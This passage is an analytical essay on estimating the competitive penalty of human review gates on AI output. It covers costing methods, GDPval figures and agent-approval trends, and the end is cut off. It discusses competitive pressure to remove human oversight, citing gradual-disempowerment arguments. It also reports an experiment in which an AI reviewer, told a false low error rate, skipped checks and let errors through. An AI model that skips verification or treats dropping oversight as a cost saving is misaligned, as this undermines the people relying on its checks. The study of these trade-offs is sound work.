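# Converting measured human-review costs into an estimate of competitive penalty

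## What review costs measure and what a competitive penalty is

Many firms now use software, increasingly AI systems, for work that employees used to do, such as pricing insurance policies or writing code. Some of these firms have a review gate, a step where a person must approve, correct or reject an output before it takes effect. A review gate costs money and takes time, and a rival may not have one. The competitive penalty of review is the shortfall in a firm's sales, profit or growth compared with what the same firm would achieve without human review.

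The cost of a review gate is fairly easy to measure, but the competitive penalty is not. Suppose an underwriter, the employee who decides whether to insure a customer and at what price, spends twelve minutes reviewing each policy that an AI system has drafted. At $60 an hour for wages, benefits and overhead, the review costs the insurer $12 a policy. The competitive penalty is the share of its market that the insurer loses because of the review. Managers can't calculate that share from the $12 alone, because it also depends on what the policy costs the insurer in total, whether the insurer raises its price, what rivals charge, how much longer customers wait and how much they mind waiting.

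### What firms measure

Human review is measured in the reviewer's minutes, the labor cost of those minutes, and latency, which is the extra time before anyone can use the output. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) reports that underwriters took 5 to 10 minutes to review and adjust a case prepared by an AI system, compared with an average of 120 minutes for underwriting by hand. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on tasks from professional work, reports that an expert needed 109 minutes on average to assess a model's output, at a cost of $86, or about $47 an hour. Review times differ so much between these two studies that a figure from one kind of work should not be carried over to another. The firms that publish such figures are also not a random sample of the firms that review.

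Latency can be far longer than the review itself. A twelve-minute check delays a policy by twelve minutes if the underwriter is free, but by three days if the file arrives on a Friday evening and waits in a queue. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured latency at a software company whose technology chief had set the goal of doubling output with AI. Code changes labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to acceptance. Over the period, the number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. These careful measurements of engineering work don't show whether the company gained or lost customers by reviewing as much as it did.

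Even as a measure of cost, minutes are incomplete, because they leave out what the review achieved. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 minutes but leaves the errors in the brief, where they can harm whoever later acts on them.

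Figures like these do not directly measure a competitive penalty. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites the 10–15% of working hours that developers at large organizations spend reviewing code, and the delay that review adds. It argues that AI reviewers leave ever fewer defects for people to find, and concludes that, given the competitive advantage of delivering software continuously, review delay is an "increasingly unacceptable tax". That may be right for some firms. But 10–15% of developers' hours is a smaller fraction of what a software product costs to make and sell, since the firm also pays for servers, sales staff and support, and even that fraction would not show how many customers the firm loses because of review.

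### Sales, profit and growth

A manager who asks what review costs the firm in the market could mean lost sales, lost profit or slower growth. These can differ a lot for the same firm.

Suppose that without review, the insurer would sell 1,000 policies a month at $600 each, with a unit cost of $480 including expected claims. Its monthly profit would be $120,000. Suppose also that each $6 increase in its price loses it 50 customers if rivals' prices don't change. The insurer now adds the review gate, which costs $12 a policy. Assume for now that the underwriters catch no errors and cause no delay. The insurer can absorb the $12, add it to the price, or split it.

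| What the insurer does | Price | Policies sold | Monthly profit | Sales penalty | Profit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbs the $12 | $600 | 1,000 | $108,000 | 0% | 10% |
| Adds half to the price | $606 | 950 | $108,300 | 5% | 9.75% |
| Adds all of it to the price | $612 | 900 | $108,000 | 10% | 10% |

The sales penalty ranges from zero to 10%, depending on a decision the insurer makes, but the profit penalty barely changes. The insurer was already charging its most profitable price, and near that price, the extra margin from a small increase makes up for most of the profit lost when customers leave. Judged by market share alone, the review gate would therefore look free in one case and expensive in the other, although the owners lose about the same amount in both.

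Review can also slow the insurer's growth, even if it absorbs the whole $12 and loses no customers at the start. If the insurer pays for expansion out of profit and would grow by 8% a year without review, a tenth less profit might reduce growth to 7.2%. After ten years, it would be about 7% smaller than it would have been without review. An insurer that expands on investors' money might not slow down at all.

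### The same firm, with and without review

The definition compares the same firm with and without review. Comparing an insurer that reviews with another that does not would be easier, since both exist, but the two are likely to differ in other ways that also affect their sales. The insurer that reviews may be older, better known, or in a line of business where mistakes are expensive.

The comparison must also specify what rivals do. For example, a complete statement of a penalty would be that an insurer sells 5% fewer policies a month than it would without review, in a market where no rival reviews and rivals keep their prices unchanged. Different assumptions about rivals would give a different penalty.

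The reason is clearest in the extreme case of perfect competition, where many small insurers sell an identical policy, each has the same unit cost however much it sells, and competition has driven the price down to that cost. If no rival reviews, the price is $480. An insurer with review has a unit cost of $492, so it will not stay in business whether it sells at a loss of $12 per policy or charges $492 and sells nothing.

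If all rivals review, the price is $492. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a survey for the British competition authority of how changes in cost affect prices, explains why: in such a market, a cost that every firm bears is added to the price in full, while a cost that only one firm bears does not change the price. The insurer with review now covers its costs, as its rivals do. It still faces a penalty, which is the gain it forgoes by keeping review, although a comparison with its rivals would show no gap. If it alone dropped the review gate, it could earn an extra $12 on every policy, or cut its price slightly and take customers from the whole market. A firm therefore has a reason to drop review in both markets, but keeping review puts it out of business only where its rivals have already dropped review.

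Real markets are less extreme, so the contrast is weaker. In one standard model that RBB Economics describes, a few firms sell an identical product and compete by choosing how much to produce. With five firms, a cost that falls on only one changes the market price a fifth as much as the same cost falling on all five.

A regulator considering whether to make review compulsory has a different question, because the rule would change every insurer's costs at once. Customers could not switch to a cheaper insurer without review, so the sales at risk would be to people who would give up insurance altogether. Losing those sales is a cost of the rule to the industry and its customers, not a competitive penalty, and an estimate of one is a poor guide to the other.

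### From minutes to lost customers

To get from the reviewer's twelve minutes to a sales penalty takes several conversions, each of which needs its own evidence.

The review cost per decision is the total labor cost of review, calculated from reviewers' minutes and wages, divided by the number of all decisions, reviewed or not. In the example, the insurer reviews every decision and makes one per policy sold, so its review cost is $12 per decision. Dividing that by the product's total cost of $492 gives a cost share of 2.4%. Because the share also depends on the product's total cost, an expensive review can have a smaller cost share than a cheap one.

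The net review cost is the review cost minus the losses the insurer avoids because reviewers catch errors, plus the cost of good outputs that reviewers wrongly reject. If review cost $12 a policy, caught errors saved $15 a policy and reviewers wrongly rejected nothing, the net review cost would be minus $3 a policy, and the insurer would be better off with review even if no customer noticed. A penalty can be negative, in which case it is an advantage.

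Pass-through is the percentage rise in price that follows a 1% rise in unit cost. When the insurer adds half of the $12 to its price, a 2.5% rise in unit cost (from $480 to $492) leads to a 1% rise in price (from $600 to $606), so pass-through is 0.4. Some studies measure pass-through in money instead and would report that the insurer passed on 50% of the cost increase. RBB Economics calls the percentage version the pass-through elasticity and the money version absolute pass-through. Anyone who takes a figure from the literature has to check which version it is.

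A firm's price elasticity is the percentage change in its sales when its price rises by 1% and rivals' prices stay the same. The insurer loses 5% of its customers when its price rises by 1%, so its elasticity is −5. The elasticity for the insurance market as a whole would be much closer to zero, because a customer who leaves one insurer usually buys from another.

Delay affects customers separately from labor cost, and economists include it in the same calculation by converting it to a price. The value of time is the price cut that would just compensate a customer for one more unit of waiting. If a customer would accept one more day's wait for $3 off, a day's delay hurts sales as much as a $3 price increase. The insurer can absorb the underwriter's wages without customers noticing, but it can make up for their wait only by cutting its price.

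For small changes, the whole chain as far as sales fits on one line:

sales penalty ≈ E × (ρ × k + v × d ÷ P)

E is the price elasticity without its minus sign, ρ is pass-through, and k is the net review cost as a fraction of what the product would cost without review. k is close to the cost share when both are small and caught errors are left out. The value of time is v, the added delay is d, and the price is P. With the insurer's numbers and one day's delay, the sum in brackets is 0.4 × 0.025 plus 3 ÷ 600, or 0.015. Multiplying this by an E of 5 gives a sales penalty of 7.5%, of which 5 percentage points come from labor cost and 2.5 from the wait.

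The formula multiplies the whole sum by the elasticity, so an insurer that has timed its underwriters precisely but knows only that its elasticity lies between 2 and 8 can only place its sales penalty between 3% and 12%. The formula also holds rivals' prices fixed. Where products differ, rivals often respond to one firm's higher price by raising their own a little, in which case the formula overstates how many customers leave. To estimate the effect on profit, the insurer also needs its margin on each policy, and to estimate the effect on growth, it needs to know where the money for expansion comes from.

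### Why the size of the penalty matters

The number is also relevant to an argument about the long-run effects of AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. As AI becomes more competitive than people, managers and officials come under pressure to remove people from decisions, and those who refuse are eventually replaced by those who comply. Losses in one area then weaken people's defenses in another, for instance when firms that profit from replacing workers use their wealth to influence policy.

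The review gate is a small, concrete case of this. Kulveit and colleagues write that a firm that keeps strict human oversight faces a "significant competitive disadvantage". They also observe that such safeguards sacrifice some value and work less well unless widely adopted, which fits the difference between a market where all rivals review and one where none does. They do not quantify the disadvantage, which leaves open how strong the pressure is. Their argument is about the direction of the pressure, and much of it concerns AI systems more capable than the ones whose outputs people review today, so the lack of a figure does not refute it.

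Some critics raise this point. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum reply, asks how strong competition between companies and states will be, and cites as counterweights the wealth and formal power that people would still hold and governments' ability to regulate companies. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include feedback that reinforces the risks but none that restrains them, as if a society could slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Whether regulation or opposition can hold back the pressure to drop review depends on how large that pressure is and how quickly it works.

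A growth penalty gives a rough idea of how long a firm takes to fall behind. The insurer that grows by 7.2% a year instead of 8% needs about 93 years to fall to half the size it would have reached without review. If review stopped its growth altogether, it would need nine years. How much higher costs hurt a firm in the market is an empirical question, but legislators, customers and the firm's owners would have far more time to act in the first case.

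## From reviewers' time to a share of total cost

The insurer's $12 a policy came from multiplying twelve minutes by $60 an hour. This figure is right only if underwriters spend every paid minute reviewing, need no supervisor and review every policy. None of this is likely, and correcting for it can raise or lower the figure substantially.

### The cost of one review

If underwriters review for 45 minutes of each paid hour and spend the rest in meetings, in training or waiting for files, their utilization is 75%. The insurer then pays for 16 minutes to get a 12-minute review, and the cost of the review rises from $12 to $16.

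Supervision and training add to the hourly cost. Suppose the insurer employs one supervisor at $72 an hour for every six underwriters, which adds $12 to the cost of each underwriter's hour. Trainers and course materials add another $3. An hour now costs $75 instead of $60, and a review costs $20. The insurer should not add the hours that underwriters spend in training, because those hours have already lowered utilization.

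If the underwriters review only 60% of policies and the AI system issues the rest alone, the review cost per decision is 60% of $20, which is $12 again. The omissions in the simple calculation happen to cancel out here, but they usually won't. In general:

review cost per decision = f × (m ÷ 60) × h ÷ u

Here f is the fraction of decisions reviewed, m is the minutes per review, h is the hourly cost of a reviewer including supervision and training, and u is utilization. Modest errors in these inputs compound. If f, m and h are each 20% higher than the insurer thinks and u is 20% lower, the true cost is more than double the estimate.

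Accountants have a standard method for this kind of calculation, called time-driven activity-based costing. Kaplan and Anderson, in *Time-Driven Activity-Based Costing*, set it out for companies that want to know what each order or customer costs them. It needs two estimates:

capacity cost rate = cost of the department ÷ its practical capacity in minutes

cost of a transaction = capacity cost rate × minutes per transaction

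Practical capacity is the time staff can work after subtracting holidays, breaks and training. For physicians, the American Association for Physician Leadership counts 40 weeks of five eight-hour days, or 96,000 minutes a year, compared with 124,800 in a full 52-week year. A physician who earns $288,000 a year therefore costs $3.00 per minute of practical capacity, but $2.31 per minute of the full year.

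The time-driven method differs from older activity-based costing in how it treats idle time. Martin, an accounting professor, summarizes an example of Kaplan and Anderson's in which a $567,000 department handles orders, inquiries and credit checks. The older method assigns 20% of the budget to credit checks and divides it by the 2,500 checks made, which gives $45.36 each. Since the three activities absorb the whole budget, that figure includes the cost of any time the staff spent idle. The time-driven method charges each check only for the minutes it takes and reports the remaining time as unused capacity. Including idle time can raise the rate a lot. In a steelmaking example from the CAUL OER Collective's *Cost Accounting and Production Capacity*, a minute on a finishing machine costs $0.72 if the company divides by the minutes it normally uses and $0.42 if it divides by practical capacity.

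Whether idle time counts toward the competitive penalty depends on what the insurer would do without review. If it employs underwriters only to review, it would also stop paying for their idle hours, so those hours belong in the review cost. If the underwriters call brokers during slack periods, the insurer would have to pay someone else for that work, so only the minutes spent reviewing count.

Kaplan and Anderson also use "time equations" to let the minutes vary with the transaction. The insurer's equation might be 7 minutes for any policy, plus 10 if the customer is new and 20 if the property has a history of claims. If 30% of customers are new and 10% of properties have past claims, the average is 12 minutes. If the insurer expands and 80% of its customers are new, the average rises to 17, even though the underwriters work as fast as before. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which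 is about researchers who check AI output, gives a reason to expect such variation. Checking time depends on the output's novelty, the available evidence, the checker's expertise and the stakes, so it can't be inferred from the output's length.

The number of minutes reviewers report also depends on how the firm asks. *Time Is Relative*, a study of cost estimation, found that people who estimate minutes per task understate their total productive time, while people who divide up a pool of hours overstate it. An insurer that asks underwriters how long a review takes will therefore tend to get a figure that is too low. Software logs avoid this problem, though they may count time when a file is open and nobody is reading it.

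Governments use a simpler calculation, the Standard Cost Model, to estimate what it costs businesses to comply with the paperwork in a regulation. Northern Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment's *Measuring Administrative Costs* (2014) is one government's manual for it. The formula is:

yearly cost = hourly cost × hours per action × number of businesses × actions per business per year

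If a rule required 20 insurers to review 50,000 policies each per year, at twelve minutes per policy and $60 an hour, it would cost them a total of $12 million a year. Officials then have to subtract the cost of what businesses would have done anyway. If half of the insurers already review every policy, the rule adds only $6 million. The model assumes a normally efficient business, so it provides little information about how costs differ between firms, which is what matters for competition. Neither method counts the errors that reviewers catch or the customers who leave because they have to wait.

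### The choice of denominator

The UK government's *Service Costing in Government* advises officials to establish what decision a costing will support, and then what the service and its units are, before they add up any costs. For review, the decision determines the denominator. Customers choose between policies, so the denominator for a competitive penalty is the total cost of a policy. An engineer who wants to make the process cheaper will naturally compare the cost of review with the cost of the process instead.

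The results from these two denominators differ more as AI gets cheaper. Suppose an insurer spends $12 per policy on review and $472 on everything else except drafting, mostly claims.

| Cost of the AI draft | Draft plus review | Review as a share of draft plus review | Total cost of a policy | Cost share of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $36 | $48 | 25% | $520 | 2.3% |
| $8 | $20 | 60% | $492 | 2.4% |
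| $1 | $13 | 92% | $485 | 2.5% |
| $0.10 | $12.10 | 99% | $484.10 | 2.5% |

In the last row, a rival without review runs the process for less than a hundredth of what the insurer pays, but its policies cost only 2.5% less to provide. Someone who saw only the process figures could easily conclude that the insurer had no chance of competing.

That conclusion may be correct when the process makes nearly the whole product. For example, a translation agency might pay $0.50 for a machine translation, $12 for a person to spend twelve minutes checking it, as the insurer does, and $3 for sales and billing. Review would then be 77% of its total cost, and a rival without review would have a unit cost of $3.50 instead of $15.50.

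A small share of total cost can also be a large share of profit. The insurer's review gate costs $12 per sale, which is only 2.4% of total cost but takes a tenth of profit. In a business that earned $15 on each sale, the same $12 would take 80%.

Finally, the number of decisions reviewed can differ from the number of products sold. The cost of a product that required 50 reviewed decisions would include 50 reviews. One review can also serve many customers. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials that tutors checked, notes that checking costs least per student in large courses. Ten hours of a tutor's time at $50 an hour costs $25 per student in a class of 20 and $1 per student in a class of 500.

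### Review and redoing in GDPval

*GDPval* shows how far review can reduce AI's apparent cost advantage. OpenAI's researchers estimated that, across 220 tasks from 44 occupations, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do one task, at a cost of $361. Reviewing a model's draft took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5, released in 2025, produced a draft in about four and a half minutes for about 76 cents. If people used every draft unchecked, GPT-5 would be 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the expert.

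*GDPval* then assumes that an expert reviews one draft and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. The expected cost of this "try once, then fix" workflow is:

expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the cost of the draft, R is the cost of review, H is the cost of the expert doing the task, and w is the fraction of drafts that expert graders preferred to a human's work. The expected cost of trying the model once is M + R + (1 − w)H. For GPT-5, w was 39%, so the expected cost is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307, which is 1.18 times cheaper than the expert alone. Measured in minutes, the workflow is 1.12 times faster. If the expert tries the model repeatedly before giving up, it is 1.63 times cheaper and 1.39 times faster. For GPT-4o, an older model, graders preferred only 12.5% of drafts, and a single try costs more than not using the model.

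Review accounts for only part of the drop from 474 to 1.18. If the expert reviewed and accepted every draft, the workflow would be about 4.2 times cheaper than the expert alone. The rest of the drop comes from redoing rejected drafts, which costs $220 per task on average, more than twice as much as reviewing.

The $220 figure pessimistically assumes that experts redo every rejected draft. When OpenAI's researchers asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, the most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only 29% of the rejected drafts and used the rest as they were, the workflow would be about 2.4 times cheaper than the expert alone.

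Lijo calculates bounds instead of assuming how long repairs take. If experts redo every failed draft from scratch, GPT-5 makes the work 1.12 times as fast. If failed drafts take no time to fix, it makes the work 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109), or 3.56, times as fast. The upper bound does not depend on how good the drafts are. Review takes 27% as long as the task itself, so even a perfect model that wrote its drafts instantly could make this workflow only about 3.7 times as fast. Both bounds are only as accurate as the 109-minute figure for review, though, and Lijo's own model of checking treats review time as something a worker chooses.

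The 109 minutes may not apply in a firm. Software timed expert graders on their first attempt at each question, while they ranked unlabeled pieces of work against each other and wrote justifications. A reviewer at a firm usually has one draft to read and nothing to write, which should be quicker. But that reviewer must find the errors, which may take longer than deciding which of two documents is better. The $86 is probably too low as a labor cost, since the researchers calculated it from median wages for each occupation, which don't include benefits or overhead. If these added 40%, an employer would pay about $120.

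*GDPval* also leaves out review of the human's work, although it acknowledges that such review is common. A law firm where a partner reads every associate's memo already pays for review, so replacing the associate's draft with an AI draft doesn't introduce that cost. If human work, including that of experts who redo failed drafts, took as long to review as a model's, the cost advantage would rise only from 1.18 to about 1.24, because experts redo most GPT-5 drafts and their work also needs review. For a model that never failed, the ceiling on speed would rise from 3.56 to about 4.5.

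Newer models fail much less often. A later conference poster on *GDPval* reports that the best model won or tied in roughly 74% of comparisons with human experts, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT‑5.5. Putting these rates into the formula, with the other inputs unchanged, gives the following results.

| Share of drafts accepted | Cost of redoing failures | Total per task | Times cheaper than the expert | Review's share of the total |
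|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | $220 | $307 | 1.18 | 28% |
| 74% (best model on the poster) | $94 | $181 | 2.0 | 48% |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | $55 | $141 | 2.6 | 61% |
| 100% | $0 | $87 | 4.2 | 99% |

The newer rates count ties as acceptable, whereas the formula counts only wins, so some of the improvement may come from the changed definition. The price of the models hardly affects the total cost. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports that Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, costs $1.04 per benchmark task, about a third as much as Anthropic's Fable 5. Even a $3 draft would change the total for GPT-5.5 by less than 2%.

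The April 2026 figure is the last that fits the formula. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which includes models released up to November 2026, both report Elo scores. These scores rate models relative to one another and don't measure how many drafts an expert would accept. But if the newest models do better than GPT-5.5, as seems likely, review now makes up most of the cost of this workflow. To save much more, a firm has to review faster or review fewer drafts.

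### How the fraction reviewed drifts

A firm can start reviewing fewer drafts without announcing a new policy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives direct data on this from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users by default to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

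The more experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that some of them switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Watching still takes up their time, but a firm that counts only approvals will miss that time. The trend may also partly reflect who stays, since people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

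Review is also less common where the work has more steps. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. One explanation it gives is that approving every step becomes impractical as steps multiply. The company used its own model to classify these actions. The true fractions may be higher, because it could not see review that its customers do later.

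Suppliers can also change the fraction. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check, instead of user approval, the default in Claude Code for individual and small-team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of the requests they saw, and 25% of interactive sessions already started with the requests switched off. A firm that never changed its own settings could therefore find that its employees approve far fewer actions than they did in July. An estimate that still used the old value of f would then overstate the firm's review cost. *Verified, not generated* recommends that universities log the checking time and the changes made for each item so that a decline shows up, and firms could do the same.

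Review costs usually fall by a smaller percentage than the number of reviews, because firms tend to drop the easy cases first. Suppose the insurer stops reviewing the simplest 40% of its policies, which took five minutes each. The remaining 60% must have taken almost 17 minutes on average for the overall average to have been twelve. Total review time therefore falls by only a sixth, and the review cost per decision falls from $20 to about $16.70. The earlier figure of $12 was based on the assumption that the policies still under review take no longer than the others.

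Keeping people involved can also save a firm money. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) uses image-recognition tasks to model how much of a task a firm should automate. Near-perfect accuracy costs far more than good accuracy, so the cheapest choice is often to automate part of the task and leave the rest to people. The part left to people shrinks when many firms use the same AI service and split its development cost. The model covers work that people do themselves, not their approval of finished work, but a firm deciding how much to review faces a similar trade-off.

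### A staffing ratio from robotaxis

Few companies publish enough to calculate human time per product sold, but Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) comes close. In February 2026, the robotaxi company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. The cars provided over 400,000 rides a week, so the 11,760 agent-hours a week come to just under 1.8 minutes per ride. If an agent-hour cost Waymo $30, which is only a guess, remote assistance would cost about 88 cents a ride. This figure already accounts for utilization, because the 70 agents include those waiting for a call.

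Remote assistance agents answer when a car requests help, and the car can reject their advice. They don't approve the car's decisions, so remote assistance is not a review gate. Calculating the fraction of decisions that involve a person would require knowing the frequency of these requests. In February 2026, US Senator Markey's office asked Waymo and six other companies how often their cars request help and how often the agents' answers change the way the vehicle drives.

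A regulator can impose a much higher ratio of operators to cars. According to Human Progress, China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles on the road, a rule it has since loosened. If all 3,000 of Waymo's cars were on the road around the clock, that rule would require 1,000 operators. At the same $30 an hour, their cost would rise from 88 cents to $12.60 a ride.

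## What caught errors are worth to the firm

The $12 that the insurer spends on reviewing each policy is not yet its net review cost, which also counts caught errors and wrong rejections:

net review cost per decision = c + (1 − q) × a × W − q × s × (L − R)

The review cost per decision is c, and the AI's error rate is q. Reviewers detect and correct a fraction s of faulty drafts, called the catch rate. The firm loses an average of L from each escaped error and spends R to repair each caught one. Reviewers also wrongly reject a fraction a of good drafts, at a cost of W each.

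Suppose 4% of the drafts contain an error that matters, and underwriters catch half of these. An error that escapes costs the insurer $500 on average, and a caught one costs $20 to repair, so each catch saves $480. Underwriters also turn away 1% of the customers whose drafts were fine, and each lost sale costs the insurer its $120 margin. Per policy, caught errors save 0.04 × 0.5 × $480, or $9.60, and wrong rejections cost 0.96 × 0.01 × $120, or $1.15. The net review cost is $12 + $1.15 − $9.60, or $3.55. That is 0.7% of what a policy would cost without review, instead of 2.5%. The labor-cost part of the sales penalty formula falls from 5 percentage points to about 1.5.

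Review would pay for itself if any one of three inputs were higher: the cost of an escaped error (above about $678), the share of errors underwriters catch (above 69%), or the share of AI drafts with errors (above 5.5%). An insurer that is unsure of all three may not know whether review costs or saves it money.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simpler rule, which leaves out repairs and wrong rejections. Review lowers the expected loss only if it reduces the error rate by more than c ÷ L. For the insurer, that threshold is $12 ÷ $500, or 2.4 percentage points. Review reduces the error rate from 4% to 2%, so it costs slightly more than it saves. The rule implies that a firm should not apply one standard to all its decisions, because L varies between them.

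The insurer's average of $500 could hide such variation. If an error costs $3,000 on a tenth of its policies and about $222 on the rest, review saves a net $46 on each policy in the first group and costs a net $9 on each of the others. Reviewing only the first group would turn a net cost of $3.55 per policy, averaged over all policies, into a net saving of about $4.60.

### How long a sensible reviewer checks

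The catch rate is not a fixed property of a reviewer, since anyone can look for longer. Lijo models how long a person should check a draft, and measures every cost in minutes. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time a reviewer takes to find an error. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. This detection curve, which Lijo takes from search theory, flattens because the reviewer has already found most of the errors.

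One more minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of later trouble. An escaped error costs L minutes and a caught one costs R, so each catch saves L − R. The reviewer should stop when the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error has fallen to:

q† = κ ÷ (L − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, repairs at 10 and escaped errors at 600, q† is 0.85%. If the AI's error rate, q, is lower than that, checking takes more time than it saves. If it is higher, the reviewer should check for κ × ln(q ÷ q†) minutes, which brings the chance of an undiscovered error down to 0.85%. A worse AI needs a longer check, but the rate of escaped errors stays the same, provided the reviewer knows the AI's true error rate.

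The table shows the model's results for that reviewer and for an over-trusting one, who believes the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does.

| AI's error rate | Informed reviewer's checking time | Drafts with an escaped error | Over-trusting reviewer's checking time | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 6.3 min | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0.8 min | 8.5% |
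| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | none | 1% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

Until the AI's error rate falls below q†, a better AI makes reviewed work faster but not more accurate. It also lowers the catch rate. The informed reviewer catches 97% of errors when the AI errs in 30% of drafts, but only 15% when it errs in 1%. A firm therefore can't apply a catch rate measured on last year's AI to this year's, even if its reviewers are just as good.

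Over-trust looks efficient if the firm measures only the reviewer's time. When the AI's error rate is 10%, an over-trusting reviewer spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, including repairs. But the extra errors that escape waste 46 minutes per draft later, so the net loss is about 34 minutes. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake, and believes the AI makes ten times as many errors as it does, wastes only about 7 minutes per draft.

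To decide whether a time saving is worth the errors that come with it, Lijo also proposes a break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the increase in escaped errors per task. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. By Lijo's calculation, the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right.

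The same calculation works for dropping a review gate. Without review, the insurer would save 12 minutes per policy and let through two more errors per hundred policies, so it would gain if an error cost less than $600, the cost of 600 minutes of an underwriter's time. The earlier figure of $678 is higher because it includes repairs and wrong rejections.

The finding that the rate of escaped errors is constant depends on the model's assumptions, which include at most one important error per draft and no false alarms. If reviewers stop as soon as they find an error, the escape rate falls slightly as the AI gets worse, from 0.84% when the AI's error rate is 2% to 0.60% when it is 30%. The escape rate also varies with the AI's error rate if the detection curve has a different shape. For any detection curve, though, reviewers who over-trust the AI are never slower or more accurate than informed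 ones.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model in 540 sessions in which AI systems did both the drafting and the reviewing. Each draft was a brief with nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions set each lookup at 3 minutes and an escaped error at 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty.

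When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but less gradually than the model predicts. In 96% of these reviews, it checked either no lines or every line. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% or higher it always checked every line.

In the main test of over-trust, a reviewer checked 40 drafts under each of two conditions. The true error rate was 30%. When told this, the reviewer let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. Using the time values in the instructions, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but let through errors valued at 135 minutes. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped, and 17.5% of briefs went out with an error. In 26 of the 40 reviews with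 this warning, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment tested only one AI model that had its costs written into its instructions, and a human reviewer may respond differently to a low stated error rate. It also couldn't test whether the rate of escaped errors stays constant, because nine lookups were enough to find every planted error.

The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. In a separate comparison, the reviewer checked every line of 20 of these briefs and corrected nothing. With no errors to catch, the net review cost equaled the full review cost.

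### How many errors people catch

Studies of human reviewers report catch rates well below those of a careful reviewer in Lijo's model. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If the insurer's underwriters caught 30% of errors instead of 50%, its net review cost would rise from $3.55 to $7.39 per policy.

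*EduPanel* (2026) asked experts whether they agreed with an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the wrong ratings overall. They objected to 55% of those that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two. The share of errors caught in a firm could be lower still, because a reviewer must correct the error as well as notice it.

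The experts also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Such false alarms can be expensive because good outputs usually far outnumber bad ones. If underwriters wrongly objected to 10% of good drafts and each objection lost the sale, the insurer would lose $11.52 per policy, almost as much as the review costs. If each objection instead took ten more minutes to clear up, the cost would be about $1 per policy.

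Natural errors may be even harder to catch. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that AI agents ran with a person, who detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' recorded errors. The record includes only errors that were noticed, and the agents made many of the corrections themselves. The figures therefore show how the person and the agents shared the work of finding errors, not what a person checking alone would catch.

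Reviewers may also not know how many errors they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. The agent's output was correct, visibly broken, or wrong in a way that didn't show. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defects, and others misread evidence of them. A firm that asks its reviewers how many errors they catch will probably get an overestimate.

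A more direct way to value a human check is to compare AI with a person to AI alone. Clinical trials more often compare physicians who have AI with physicians who don't, which answers a different question. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials that allow both comparisons:

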